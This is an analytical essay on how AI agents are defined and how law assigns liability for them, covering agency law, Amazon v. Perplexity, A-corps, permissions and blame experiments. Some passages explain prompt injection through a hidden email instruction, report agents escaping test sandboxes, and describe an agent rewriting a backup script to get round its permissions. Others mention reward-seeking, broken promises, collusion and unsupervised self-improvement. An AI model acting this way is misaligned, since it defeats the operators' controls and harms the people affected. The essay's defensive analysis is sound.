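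This user has much less information than she needs. She cannot be sure beforehand that a general-purpose agent can run a shop, and afterwards she can measure the profit much more easily than she can check whether the agent earned it honestly. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal what she would want to know. That duty is hard to apply to software, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows". Developers can read the intermediate reasoning that an agent writes down, but Kolt warns that this reasoning might not accurately reflect how the agent works.

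Her instruction also leaves a lot open, such as which website to use and how to market the goods. Agency law requires a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask her. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that computer scientists and lawyers both recognise this problem of incomplete instructions, although their ideas of an agent only partly overlap. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about the user's goals so that they ask more often. But an agent that asks too often saves its user little work and can cause approval fatigue.

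Loyalty is a problem even if the software has no interests of its own, because it may serve its developer instead of its user. An agent might use a customer's confidential information for personalised marketing or to train new models, or buy the bakery's flour from a mill that pays the developer a commission. Kolt considers a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to justify how its actions benefit the user. This would expose some conflicts of interest, but an agent that can deceive its user can also write a plausible justification.

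Finally, agents can delegate. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach her. AI agents can create further agents in seconds, and they can hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs for humans. In one listing from February 2026, an agent sought someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. The site is experimental and some users call it a scam, but it shows how an agent's instructions could reach people who have never dealt with its principal.

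### Why the usual remedies work poorly

The $200 bonus has no effect on purchasing software that has no motive to earn money. A developer could train the software to seek money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver has argued that this would create the kind of conflict of interest agency law is supposed to prevent. Kolt adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, and no reward can make an agent understand an unfamiliar task. The newer evidence of reward-seeking suggests that training can give models something like a motive, but the customer does not control the reward used in training.

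AI agents are difficult to supervise, partly because their speed tires human reviewers and partly because some decisions, such as how to run a business, are hard for anyone to evaluate. Other AI systems could check their work, but they may fail in the same ways. However, software can keep a far more complete record of its actions than an employee does, which makes accidents easier to investigate.

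A principal can dismiss a human agent, and a court can fine one. A company can shut down an AI agent, but doing so seriously harms the company if its business depends on the agent, and a fine cannot deter software that is not motivated by money. The agent's developer and deployer do have assets and reputations, so penalties can still change how they build and supervise agents.

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about technical controls. They argue that ordinary software engineering already addresses several concerns of agency law, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. They point especially to client-server architectures, in which one program has to request services from another. For example, a payment server can reject every order above $500 that an agent places. This limit strongly protects against an agent exceeding its authority, but it would not stop the agent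 from spending $400 with the wrong supplier.

### The view that an AI agent is a tool

Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its sole Reporter, objects to borrowing from agency law in this way. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), she calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is not the common-law agent of either. Agency requires two persons who consent to the relationship, and software is not a person. An agent must also be able to pay for losses it causes, which software without assets cannot do. Greater autonomy would not make software a person or give it assets.

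Kolt and DeMott disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Kolt does not apply agency law directly to software. DeMott worries that borrowing only parts of agency law separates its terms from the rules that give them meaning. One such rule treats a principal as knowing the important facts that her agent knows. If it applied to AI agents, the law could treat the bakery owner as knowing about a flour recall because her software had processed the notice among 3,000 other emails. DeMott recognizes that this could simplify lawsuits, because a customer who fell ill would not have to prove what the owner had read. Mik is wary of applying a rule about human knowledge to information stored in a neural network, which is difficult to extract.

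### Who pays under each view

Suppose a business owner tells her AI agent to order 500 kilograms of flour from a mill, and it orders 5,000. Under agency rules, the agent had no actual authority for the larger order, but the mill could still rely on apparent authority if the owner had led it to believe that the agent could place such orders. If the law instead treats the agent as a tool, the order is hers, as if she had mistyped the quantity. Either way, she may have to pay the mill and try to recover the money from the developer if the AI product was defective.

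The two views differ more when the agent harms someone outside the deal. Suppose it breaks into a rival's database to find out what the rival pays for flour. Under agency law, a principal is liable for wrongs within the agent's actual authority, for wrongs she later ratifies, and for foreseeable harm caused by her own negligence in selecting or supervising the agent. The owner could argue that she never authorised a break-in. Kolt cites Oliver's warning that such rules would reward operators for giving up control, because the more autonomous the agent, the less likely its principal is to be liable.

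Treating the agent as a tool removes that defence, since there is no second actor to blame. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website rather than a separate entity. DeMott thinks apparent authority could still help people who deal with software that a company presents as its representative. Mik replies that these people may not need that doctrine if the company is already responsible for its tools, and that a shopping site's customer may not distinguish the company from its bot.

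But an owner who counts as the user of a tool is not necessarily at fault. She may have chosen a reputable product and set sensible limits, and the developer may say that it could not have foreseen this sequence of actions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) identifies this as the central difficulty for tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Yao would apply ordinary rules on defective products and warnings when someone uses an agent purely as a tool, but would treat "collaborative planning" and "autonomous drift" as separate categories.

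Rossini (2026) concludes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that build the underlying models. A model developer may have no contract with the bakery and may not know what tools another company connected to its model, yet it has considerable influence over what the agent does. Krook describes the developer as a third person in the relationship, whose safeguards and standing instructions shape the agent's response to every request. The EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to providers and deployers, but those duties do not by themselves determine who compensates a victim.

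Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The developer would bear more of the loss if its tests had shown that the agent confused 500 with 5,000, and the owner would bear more if she had switched off a spending limit. Krook goes further and proposes strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for developers whose agents cause public harm or systemic risks. This would close much of the gap, but developers would pay even for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

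Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, so a similar rule for AI would hold a specialised purchasing agent to a higher standard of care than a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

### Electronic agents and unwanted contracts

American legislators dealt with one part of this problem before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic messages, without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw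 the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the party the contract would bind.

These laws treat an electronic agent as a tool, despite the name. It owes no loyalty to anyone and does not need to consent. The definition covers even a simple script that reorders flour whenever stocks fall below a set level, so it would be too broad for a rule about the dangers of AI agents. That breadth suits these laws, because the mill selling the flour needs to know that an automated order can be valid however simple or sophisticated the software is.

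These laws are less helpful with a contract that nobody wanted. The uniform act lets an individual undo her own mistake when she deals with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave her no chance to correct the error and she promptly meets certain conditions. This rule could help a baker who types an extra zero on the mill's automated order page. It does not cover a mistake by her own software, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake to get out of buying the extra 4,500 kilograms. A court might then consider whether the mill had reason to suspect an error, perhaps because the bakery had never ordered more than a tonne.

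### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has raised the question of who acts when an agent uses a website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a shopper asks it to find an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

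Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a useful precedent for Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

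On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal law covers whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the Assistant a tool that the shopper uses to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, which the judges did not regard as accessing Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

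The case is ongoing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place on 10 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling concerned a temporary order and held only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the existing record. Because the ruling depended on how the software works, new evidence about Perplexity's servers could matter a great deal.

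The ruling fits DeMott's view that the agent is an instrument, but the shopper controls it only loosely. Perplexity sends the instructions for each click, and Staufer and colleagues found that a Comet user can hardly intervene once a task has started. The judges did not have to decide who would pay if the Assistant bought the wrong television. Deciding the question of access also does not settle what Perplexity may do with the screenshots, which could show a shopper's past orders or home address. Someone who started from the duty of loyalty would examine Perplexity's use of the screenshots early.

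### Harm from a faithful agent

Amazon is a third party to this relationship, and it would still object even if the Assistant served every shopper perfectly. An analyst who looks only for disloyalty or exceeded authority can easily miss such harms. For example, the bakery's agent might get cheap flour by threatening small mills with false reviews. If the owner approved, she would have no complaint against the agent, but the mills would.

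Kolt warns that an agent faithful to one user may engage in unfair price discrimination or buy goods that damage the environment, and that agents working for competing sellers may learn to collude. An agent that obeys its user without limits is also useful to criminals. Krook considers people whom an agent hires for small jobs that together make up a crime. A courier who delivers one parcel without knowing what is in it could become a suspect.

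Kolt concludes that AI agents should serve a wider range of interests than those of their users. But it is unclear how an agent could owe loyalty to both sides of a negotiation. Kolt himself cites the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who wrote that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". Keeping the agent loyal to its principal but limiting what it may do for her would probably be more workable. The common law already does this to some extent, since human agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions. Lawmakers would still have to decide which lawful but harmful actions to prohibit, and the relationship between principal and agent offers little guidance on that.

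### Identifying the agent that acted

All these rules assume that investigators can tell which agent did what, and for whom. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard this could become. A man lets Anthropic's Claude improve his slow home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on a GPT model, and works with a group of small Qwen agents and the household's Alexa. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the routing.

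The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. Everything that worked towards the faster connection could also count as a single agent. This choice affects who is responsible, since the software came from several companies and only some of it may have contributed to the break-in.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human principal, much as banks must establish who is behind a transaction, from "thick" identification. Thick identification separates AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could reward or punish the right one. They consider it necessary because agents will increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and holding humans liable will not always prevent harm. DeMott's view requires only thin identification,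 because she treats AI agents as tools, which the law does not punish.

To address both, the paper proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate traceable to the A-corp and its human owners. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant other AIs limited permissions. Since an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, the manager would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources, and the survivors would behave like coherent agents that avoid damages because of the expense.

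This mechanism depends heavily on AI managers having goals stable enough to protect, which research has not yet established. Competition might eventually remove badly run A-corps, but people could suffer harm in the meantime. Oliver's objection applies too, because an AI that guards its own assets may put them ahead of its owners' interests. Shruti Rajagopalan objects more broadly, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute or replace. A-corps would keep human owners but have AI managers.

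The certificates would probably work best for contracts and payments, because a seller or bank can refuse to deal with an agent that has none. They would help less in the home network example. A router that accepts a default password will accept it from an agent without a certificate, so the FBI would still depend on whatever logs the companies had kept.

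## Definitions by software architecture

Engineers tend to define an agent by its parts: a model, an execution loop, and tools with permissions attached. In the home network story, an engineer would see the router's default password as the weak point, regardless of who the agent was working for. Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of the term, settled in 2025 on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". When the French company Mistral advertised agents as autonomous systems that plan and take actions, he translated this as "a system prompt plus a bundle of tools running in a loop". The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the harness gives the model with each request.

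Willison contrasts his definition with a vaguer one from an OpenAI press pack, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". After an accident, an investigator using Willison's definition would know to inspect the system's tools. OpenAI's definition mentions a user but no component to inspect.

### A chat window and a database

Jego and Marcel Osmond make a detailed legal argument for the engineers' view. They assembled a definition from the web pages of six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and the business software company C3.ai. Under this definition, an agentic AI system is an autonomous computer system that pursues defined goals by perceiving its context, planning, and acting in several steps. It works through tools, external systems and other agents, and needs minimal human intervention once given its objectives. It adapts to human feedback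 and operates within prescribed instructions and guardrails.

In their view, a huge, state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model is "highly agentic" if it runs in an execution loop and can write to a database.

Suppose a dental clinic wants to delete the appointments of patients who have moved away. A receptionist asks the stronger model in a chat window for a database command, and the model leaves out the condition that limits the deletion to those patients. The command has no effect until she copies it into the database program, and she may notice the omission before then. If the older model makes the same mistake in a loop with write access, the harness runs the command and deletes every appointment.

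However, the two cases differ in both the quality of the model and its access. Suppose the stronger model makes this mistake once in 1,000 requests, the older one makes it once in 100, and the receptionist catches nine mistakes out of ten. The clinic would then lose its appointments once in 10,000 requests with the stronger model in the chat window, and once in 100 with the older model in the loop. The older model and the missing human check each account for a factor of ten in that hundredfold difference.

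A system with no agency in this sense can still do harm. The receptionist might paste the faulty command without reading it, or a patient might follow a chatbot's wrong advice about painkillers.

### Four charges against official definitions

Osmond and Jego use their account of the loop to criticise how public bodies describe agents. They first object to human-like language, such as saying that agents reason, decide or make judgement calls. They fear that this language will lead regulators to examine a system's supposed judgement instead of the code and permissions that control its actions. After the clinic's accident, an inspector would learn more by asking why the agent's account could delete every appointment than by asking why the agent judged so badly. The advice to examine code and permissions is sound even if, as Carlsmith argues, people can usefully call some text-predicting systems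 planners.

The second criticism is that some European documents confuse agents with groups of agents, because they reserve "agentic AI" for several agents working together. Osmond and Jego argue that a single model running in a loop with write access can do serious damage, while a group of models that only exchange messages may have little effect on the world. They are right that a rule should not apply only to systems with more than one agent.

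The number of agents still affects what a system can do and how much computation it can waste, so an inspector who looked only at its tools would miss both effects. Willison quotes Anthropic's description of a research system in which a lead agent directs several others. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but such systems typically use about fifteen times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as an ordinary chat. Early versions sometimes started fifty agents for a simple question.

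Third, they dispute the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. Removing supervision from a chatbot does not turn it into an agent, because someone has to write the code that reads the model's output as a command and runs it. They call this a structural difference, and it is useful in practice because it lets us identify a person who made a decision.

But agents with loops differ too. A loop may run twice or two thousand times, and a harness can require approval at every step or never. Osmond and Jego rely on such differences themselves when they warn that rules aimed at "Level 4 or 5" systems would create a "safe harbour" for Level 3 agents, which plan and act in several steps but keep nothing afterwards. The loop is also a poor threshold for danger. The clinic's deletion took one command, so a program that called the model once, ran the result and stopped could also have caused it.

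The last charge is that several official texts describe agents as learning from experience, when an agent's memory is usually just stored text that the harness feeds back to an unchanged model. Osmond and Jego worry that a law based on this mistake might require companies to recertify a system that has not changed.

The paper's own view of an agent, however, includes the stored text as part of the system. Suppose the clinic's agent saves a note that one dentist never needs to confirm cancellations. The next day, the model is the same, but the agent cancels that dentist's appointments without asking. A rule could sensibly require a review when such notes change, whether or not anyone calls the change learning. The paper comes close to this when it urges regulators to examine what developers store, what the system retrieves, and how the prompt instructs the model to use it.

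Most of the same criticisms apply to their definition. "Planning" is one of the words they object to elsewhere, "minimal human intervention" is a matter of degree, and adapting to feedback sounds a lot like learning. The definition mentions neither the loop nor permissions. Read literally, it also excludes an agent that breaks out of its guardrails, because it requires agents to operate within them. These problems probably come from the sources, which are developers' web pages and contain much of the marketing language that the authors criticise. Willison's shorter definition fits their argument better.

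### Harms that a list of permissions reveals

An investigator who takes this approach starts by listing what the agent can access. Suppose the dental clinic's agent answers emails about appointments. Its account lets it read the inbox and the patients' notes, send messages, and change anything in the appointment database. It needs only a small part of that access to move appointments, but the contractor who installed the agent reused an administrator's account to save time.

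Like steps, permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. An agent that can both read patients' notes and send email can leak a diagnosis by attaching the wrong file. Checking such combinations makes the review much longer, because an agent with 20 permissions has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to check, and some leaks may involve three permissions.

Outsiders can exploit these combinations through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. An email to the clinic might contain an instruction to forward the next day's patient list to an unfamiliar address. The model receives the clinic's instructions and the email as text in the same context window, so it may follow the attacker's instruction as if it came from the clinic.

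When OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it reported that the underlying model had recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal test. A second model could pause the agent if it detected suspicious content. Willison doubted that these defences would hold against outside attackers. He advised users to start a fresh session for each task, so that Operator could not use earlier logins, and to enter payment details only at the checkout. This limits what an attacker can reach if an injection succeeds, so the advice should remain useful even as models get better at recognising attacks.

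The list also shows which actions nobody can undo. The clinic could let the agent mark appointments as cancelled but not erase them, so that a receptionist could restore them after a mistake. This takes almost no effort and does not require anyone to predict the agent's mistakes.

Several parties control these settings. The developer of the harness decides whether it requests approval before running a command. The contractor chose the account, and the clinic's manager could have asked for one with fewer permissions. The company that sells the appointment software decides whether its connection for agents includes a command to delete everything. Tool suppliers like this company hardly appear in analyses based on goals or principals, although they may be able to prevent the same accident at thousands of clinics.

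Osmond and Jego describe a deployer that takes a publicly released model, wraps it in a loop built with the software toolkit LangChain, and connects it to a live database. They argue that this deployer has fundamentally changed what the system can do, so a law that treats the model's developer as the maker and the deployer as a mere user misplaces responsibility. Their argument seems right for the choice of database access, but it is less convincing for prompt injection, because the model's developer has far more influence than the deployer over how readily the model follows instructions in hostile text.

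### How firmly permissions bind an agent

Osmond and Jego go further and say that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its system prompt, its tool permissions and the code around it. But the system prompt is not a strict bound, because a model usually follows an instruction not to delete appointments but can still fail to. If the agent's database account has no deletion rights, the agent cannot delete them whatever the model writes. Osmond and Jego draw this distinction themselves when they discuss a proposal for agents that check their own plans against a treaty. They dismiss it as "merely advanced prompt engineering" and prefer access controls and sandboxes.

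Access controls can fail too. Reports from 2026, including Fernández-Macías's account of OpenAI agents that escaped isolated test environments, describe models working around restrictions their operators had set. Osmond and Jego allow for cases where a developer failed to install adequate controls. But if every escape counts as proof that the controls were inadequate, no escape could count against their claim, which would then mean only that an agent can do whatever the computers around it allow.

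An agent may be able to do things its operator has not permitted. Suppose the clinic removes the agent's right to delete appointments but still lets it edit the script that makes the nightly backup. That script runs under an administrator's account, so the agent can delete appointments by rewriting it. A weak model may never find this route, but a stronger one may find it while trying to free up disk space. The model's capability therefore affects how far a written list of permissions can be trusted.

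In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) doubt that anyone can list all of an agent's possible actions in advance. Their Microsoft-funded white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology draws on interviews and workshops with practitioners. They recommend letting operators withdraw authorisation in response to the agent's behaviour, and recording the scope of authority behind each action. The clinic might let its agent's access expire every evening and suspend it after twenty cancellations in a minute. The cancellation limit would not have stopped the single command that erased every appointment, so the clinic would still need the narrower account.

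Even with these weaknesses, permissions are easier to regulate than levels of autonomy, and an inspector can test them by trying a forbidden command on a copy of the database. A rule that agents may not erase health records without separate approval would also cover a fixed workflow in which a model picks one of two commands. Tang and Saadé note that Anthropic distinguishes such workflows from agents, but the patients would lose their appointments whichever kind of system erased the records. To deal with the backup script, the rule would need to require testing what the agent can do as well as checking which permissions its operator has granted.

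Slow social harms are much harder to find this way. If the agent works perfectly and the clinic dismisses two receptionists, the agent's permissions stay the same. If 5,000 clinics used an agent that gives the earliest appointments to whoever answers email fastest, patients who rarely go online would wait longer across the country, yet each clinic's list would include only ordinary calendar access. Someone would have to compare waiting times across many clinics to notice the problem.

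### Minimum requirements and graded description

An alternative is to define agents by what they do and treat architecture as evidence. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, plan and act in several steps to pursue goals while adapting to circumstances, and keep an updated representation of its environment that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots and systems that only classify items do not qualify.

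Systems that meet all three requirements are then graded as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of the five dimensions that Lassiter and Bent later collected tests for. A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. Bent rates its interaction with the environment and its goals as threshold because it has simple sensors and a single job, and its autonomy and consistency over time as intermediate because it stores a map and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. Learning is its weakest dimension. A personal assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls is intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it is threshold. These ratings are illustrative, and Bent acknowledges that the field still needs quantitative tests.

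Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the details, and warns against classifying systems by architecture alone. Two systems with similar designs can differ in whether they count as agents because of how they are deployed. For example, the clinic could run the same model and loop on a practice copy of its database or on the live one, but only changes to the live database would affect patients.

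Under this approach, some recommender systems may qualify as agents if they keep a lasting record of each user and meaningfully affect what users do. It could therefore draw attention to the gradual shifts in preferences that worried Chan and colleagues, which a search for loops and write access might miss. But because it requires a persistent representation, it might exclude a coding agent that starts every session with no memory, even though that agent can delete a database within a single session. Whether it does depends on whether an "interaction" means a session or a single step. Bent's scheme is probably more useful for describing systems consistently than for deciding which of them a safety rule should cover.

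### The dispute over perplexity

Late in 2026, a public exchange between leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic raised the related question of whether a measurement of the model can indicate how dangerous the finished system will be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own measurements on 22 November. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

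Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i in a text of N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on that text is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

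Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the initial training on text. Pachocki argues that other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence this stage produces. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

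A limit on perplexity alone would have missed much of the training that made OpenAI's models useful in a loop. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in pretraining, although they were almost three years apart. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with dramatically improving models' ability to pursue objectives as agents, for example in software engineering.

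Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They add that companies could cheat, for example with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives the letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing it, however capable the model is otherwise. They still favour a limit, ideally enforced by an outside body. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan is concerned that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or would use the time to find better training methods.

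Including reinforcement learning in the measurement would answer Kaplan's objection, but the measurement would still describe a model rather than its deployment. In a short note, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) observes that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do with an API key, the credential that lets a program use another service. A general capability score also does not show which keys a particular clinic has given its agent. The table shows how three changes would affect the clinic's agent if everything else stayed the same.

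| Change | Perplexity after pretraining | Ability of the finished model | Records that one bad command can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pretrains a better model | Lower | Usually higher | Same |
| The developer adds reinforcement learning | Same | Usually higher | Same |
| The clinic grants write access to patient records | Same | Same | Many more |

The last column does not show how likely a bad command is, or whether the model could get around its permissions. Both depend partly on the model, so a regulator has reason to examine the model as well as the clinic's settings.

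Kaplan mainly worries that AI companies will allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, without human oversight. The company doing this would train the model, write the loop and grant the permissions, perhaps without releasing a product. A rule for clinics and other deployers would not apply to it, but a rule about permissions could if it covered internal use. Such a rule might require a person's approval before an agent starts a large training run.

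## Definitions that locate agency in social relations

Some sociologists and anthropologists think that whether something is an agent depends on how people treat it. On this view, the dental clinic's booking software could be an agent if the staff treat it as a colleague but not if they treat it as a calendar, even though its loop and permissions are the same in both cases. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, apply this view to AI, arguing that agency is a status people grant in particular settings rather than a property a model has to some degree. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model is an agent even if both understand its code correctly. The paper cites an experiment in which some people who used a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not.

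### Agency as a status

Timaite and Castelle borrow their account of agency from the linguistic anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns how others respond to the person acting, by praising or blaming them, recognising their right to act and expecting them to meet certain duties. A receptionist who cancels the wrong appointment has both. She could have checked the name, and her manager can ask her to explain herself or stop her from cancelling appointments in future. Booking software can cancel the same appointment, but blaming it would achieve little.

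These abilities and duties can be spread across several parties. The driver of an ordinary car steers it and is responsible for a crash. In a self-driving car, the person behind the wheel shares control with software that a distant company designed, and people argue about who should be responsible for a crash.

On this view, talk of "increasing agency" makes no sense. Timaite and Castelle quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". They direct this criticism at Chan and colleagues' four characteristics in particular, and at later industry papers that treat agency as a product feature.

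### What AI researchers left out

Timaite and Castelle studied how AI researchers have understood agency since the mid-1990s. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "language agent", read the most cited results, and followed citations to and from these works. They picked a few typical definitions, then checked six from the 1990s, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, against Enfield and Kockelman's list.

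All six definitions give an agent control over its behaviour and some ability to direct that behaviour towards a goal. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, a researcher on multi-agent systems, includes any form of accountability. In his account, an agent that helps another can expect help in return. The other five treat agency purely as a property of the individual, although an alternative was available at the time. In 1997, Jeffrey Bradshaw distinguished "descriptive" definitions, which list an agent's properties, from "ascriptive" ones, which depend on the observer, and noted that many researchers found the descriptive kind more acceptable.

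Timaite and Castelle find the same gap in recent work on language models, and are especially critical of experiments on deception. They argue that a researcher who tells a model that it wants to achieve something, and designs the task so that it must deceive to succeed, has already treated the model as having a duty to follow instructions. They conclude that language models are agents, "but only for these researchers".

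The study shows that several influential definitions ignore accountability. It cannot show how common this was, because the authors chose the examples. The omission is unsurprising, since most of the researchers who wrote these definitions wanted to build software and had no reason to decide who should be held accountable for its mistakes. The point about deception is fair for experiments that give the model its motive, but it is weaker against newer designs. Højmark and colleagues, for example, did not tell o3 to want a reward, and the number of promises it broke is the same whether or not a reader calls o3 an agent.

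### Blaming the software

Timaite and Castelle worry mainly that if the public believes AI systems are agents, a company can present an accident as something the agent did and escape questions about its own decisions. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability for a product by pointing to its supposed agency, and they expect this to become easier if the law ever makes AI agents legal persons. Air Canada tried something similar, without success, in the chatbot case described earlier. The airline called its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill.

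Chan and colleagues had answered a version of this objection two years earlier, in which critics call AI agency a myth that hides the decisions of companies and the often exploited workers behind AI systems. They share the critics' concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people remain responsible however much agency a system has, and that people who consider AI agency impossible will not recognise when they are giving up their own. For example, a clinic manager who believes that her booking software only follows instructions has no reason to check whether it now decides which patients wait longest.

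California has since separated agency from responsibility in law. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, describes AI as varying in its level of autonomy. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies, so a developer can argue that the clinic was at fault.

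### Evidence on where the blame goes

A definition can separate agency from responsibility even if the people who use the word do not. Several experiments on how people assign blame have had mixed results.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 101 people to divide responsibility after an AI showed violent videos to a small child. Some read about "Tony", an AI described as situationally aware and fond of the guitar, and others read about an unnamed algorithm. Tony received 10% of the responsibility and the algorithm 6%, while the company received 23% when the AI was Tony and 29% when it was the algorithm. This supports Timaite and Castelle, but only weakly, because the drop in the company's share barely reached statistical significance. In another of Joo's experiments, people rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less. In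 that experiment, giving the AI a personality did not reduce the blame on the company.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied the AI's autonomy instead of its personality. In their story, an AI hacks bank accounts to make money for a user. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. When a later version of the story included the developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. More autonomy shifted blame away from the user far more than from the developer. However, this developer had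 skipped its safety tests or ignored the results, which gave participants an obvious reason to blame it.

Joo's contrast between shares and separate ratings matters in court because American juries often divide fault into percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 people act as jurors in cases involving harms such as a leaked manuscript and lost business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

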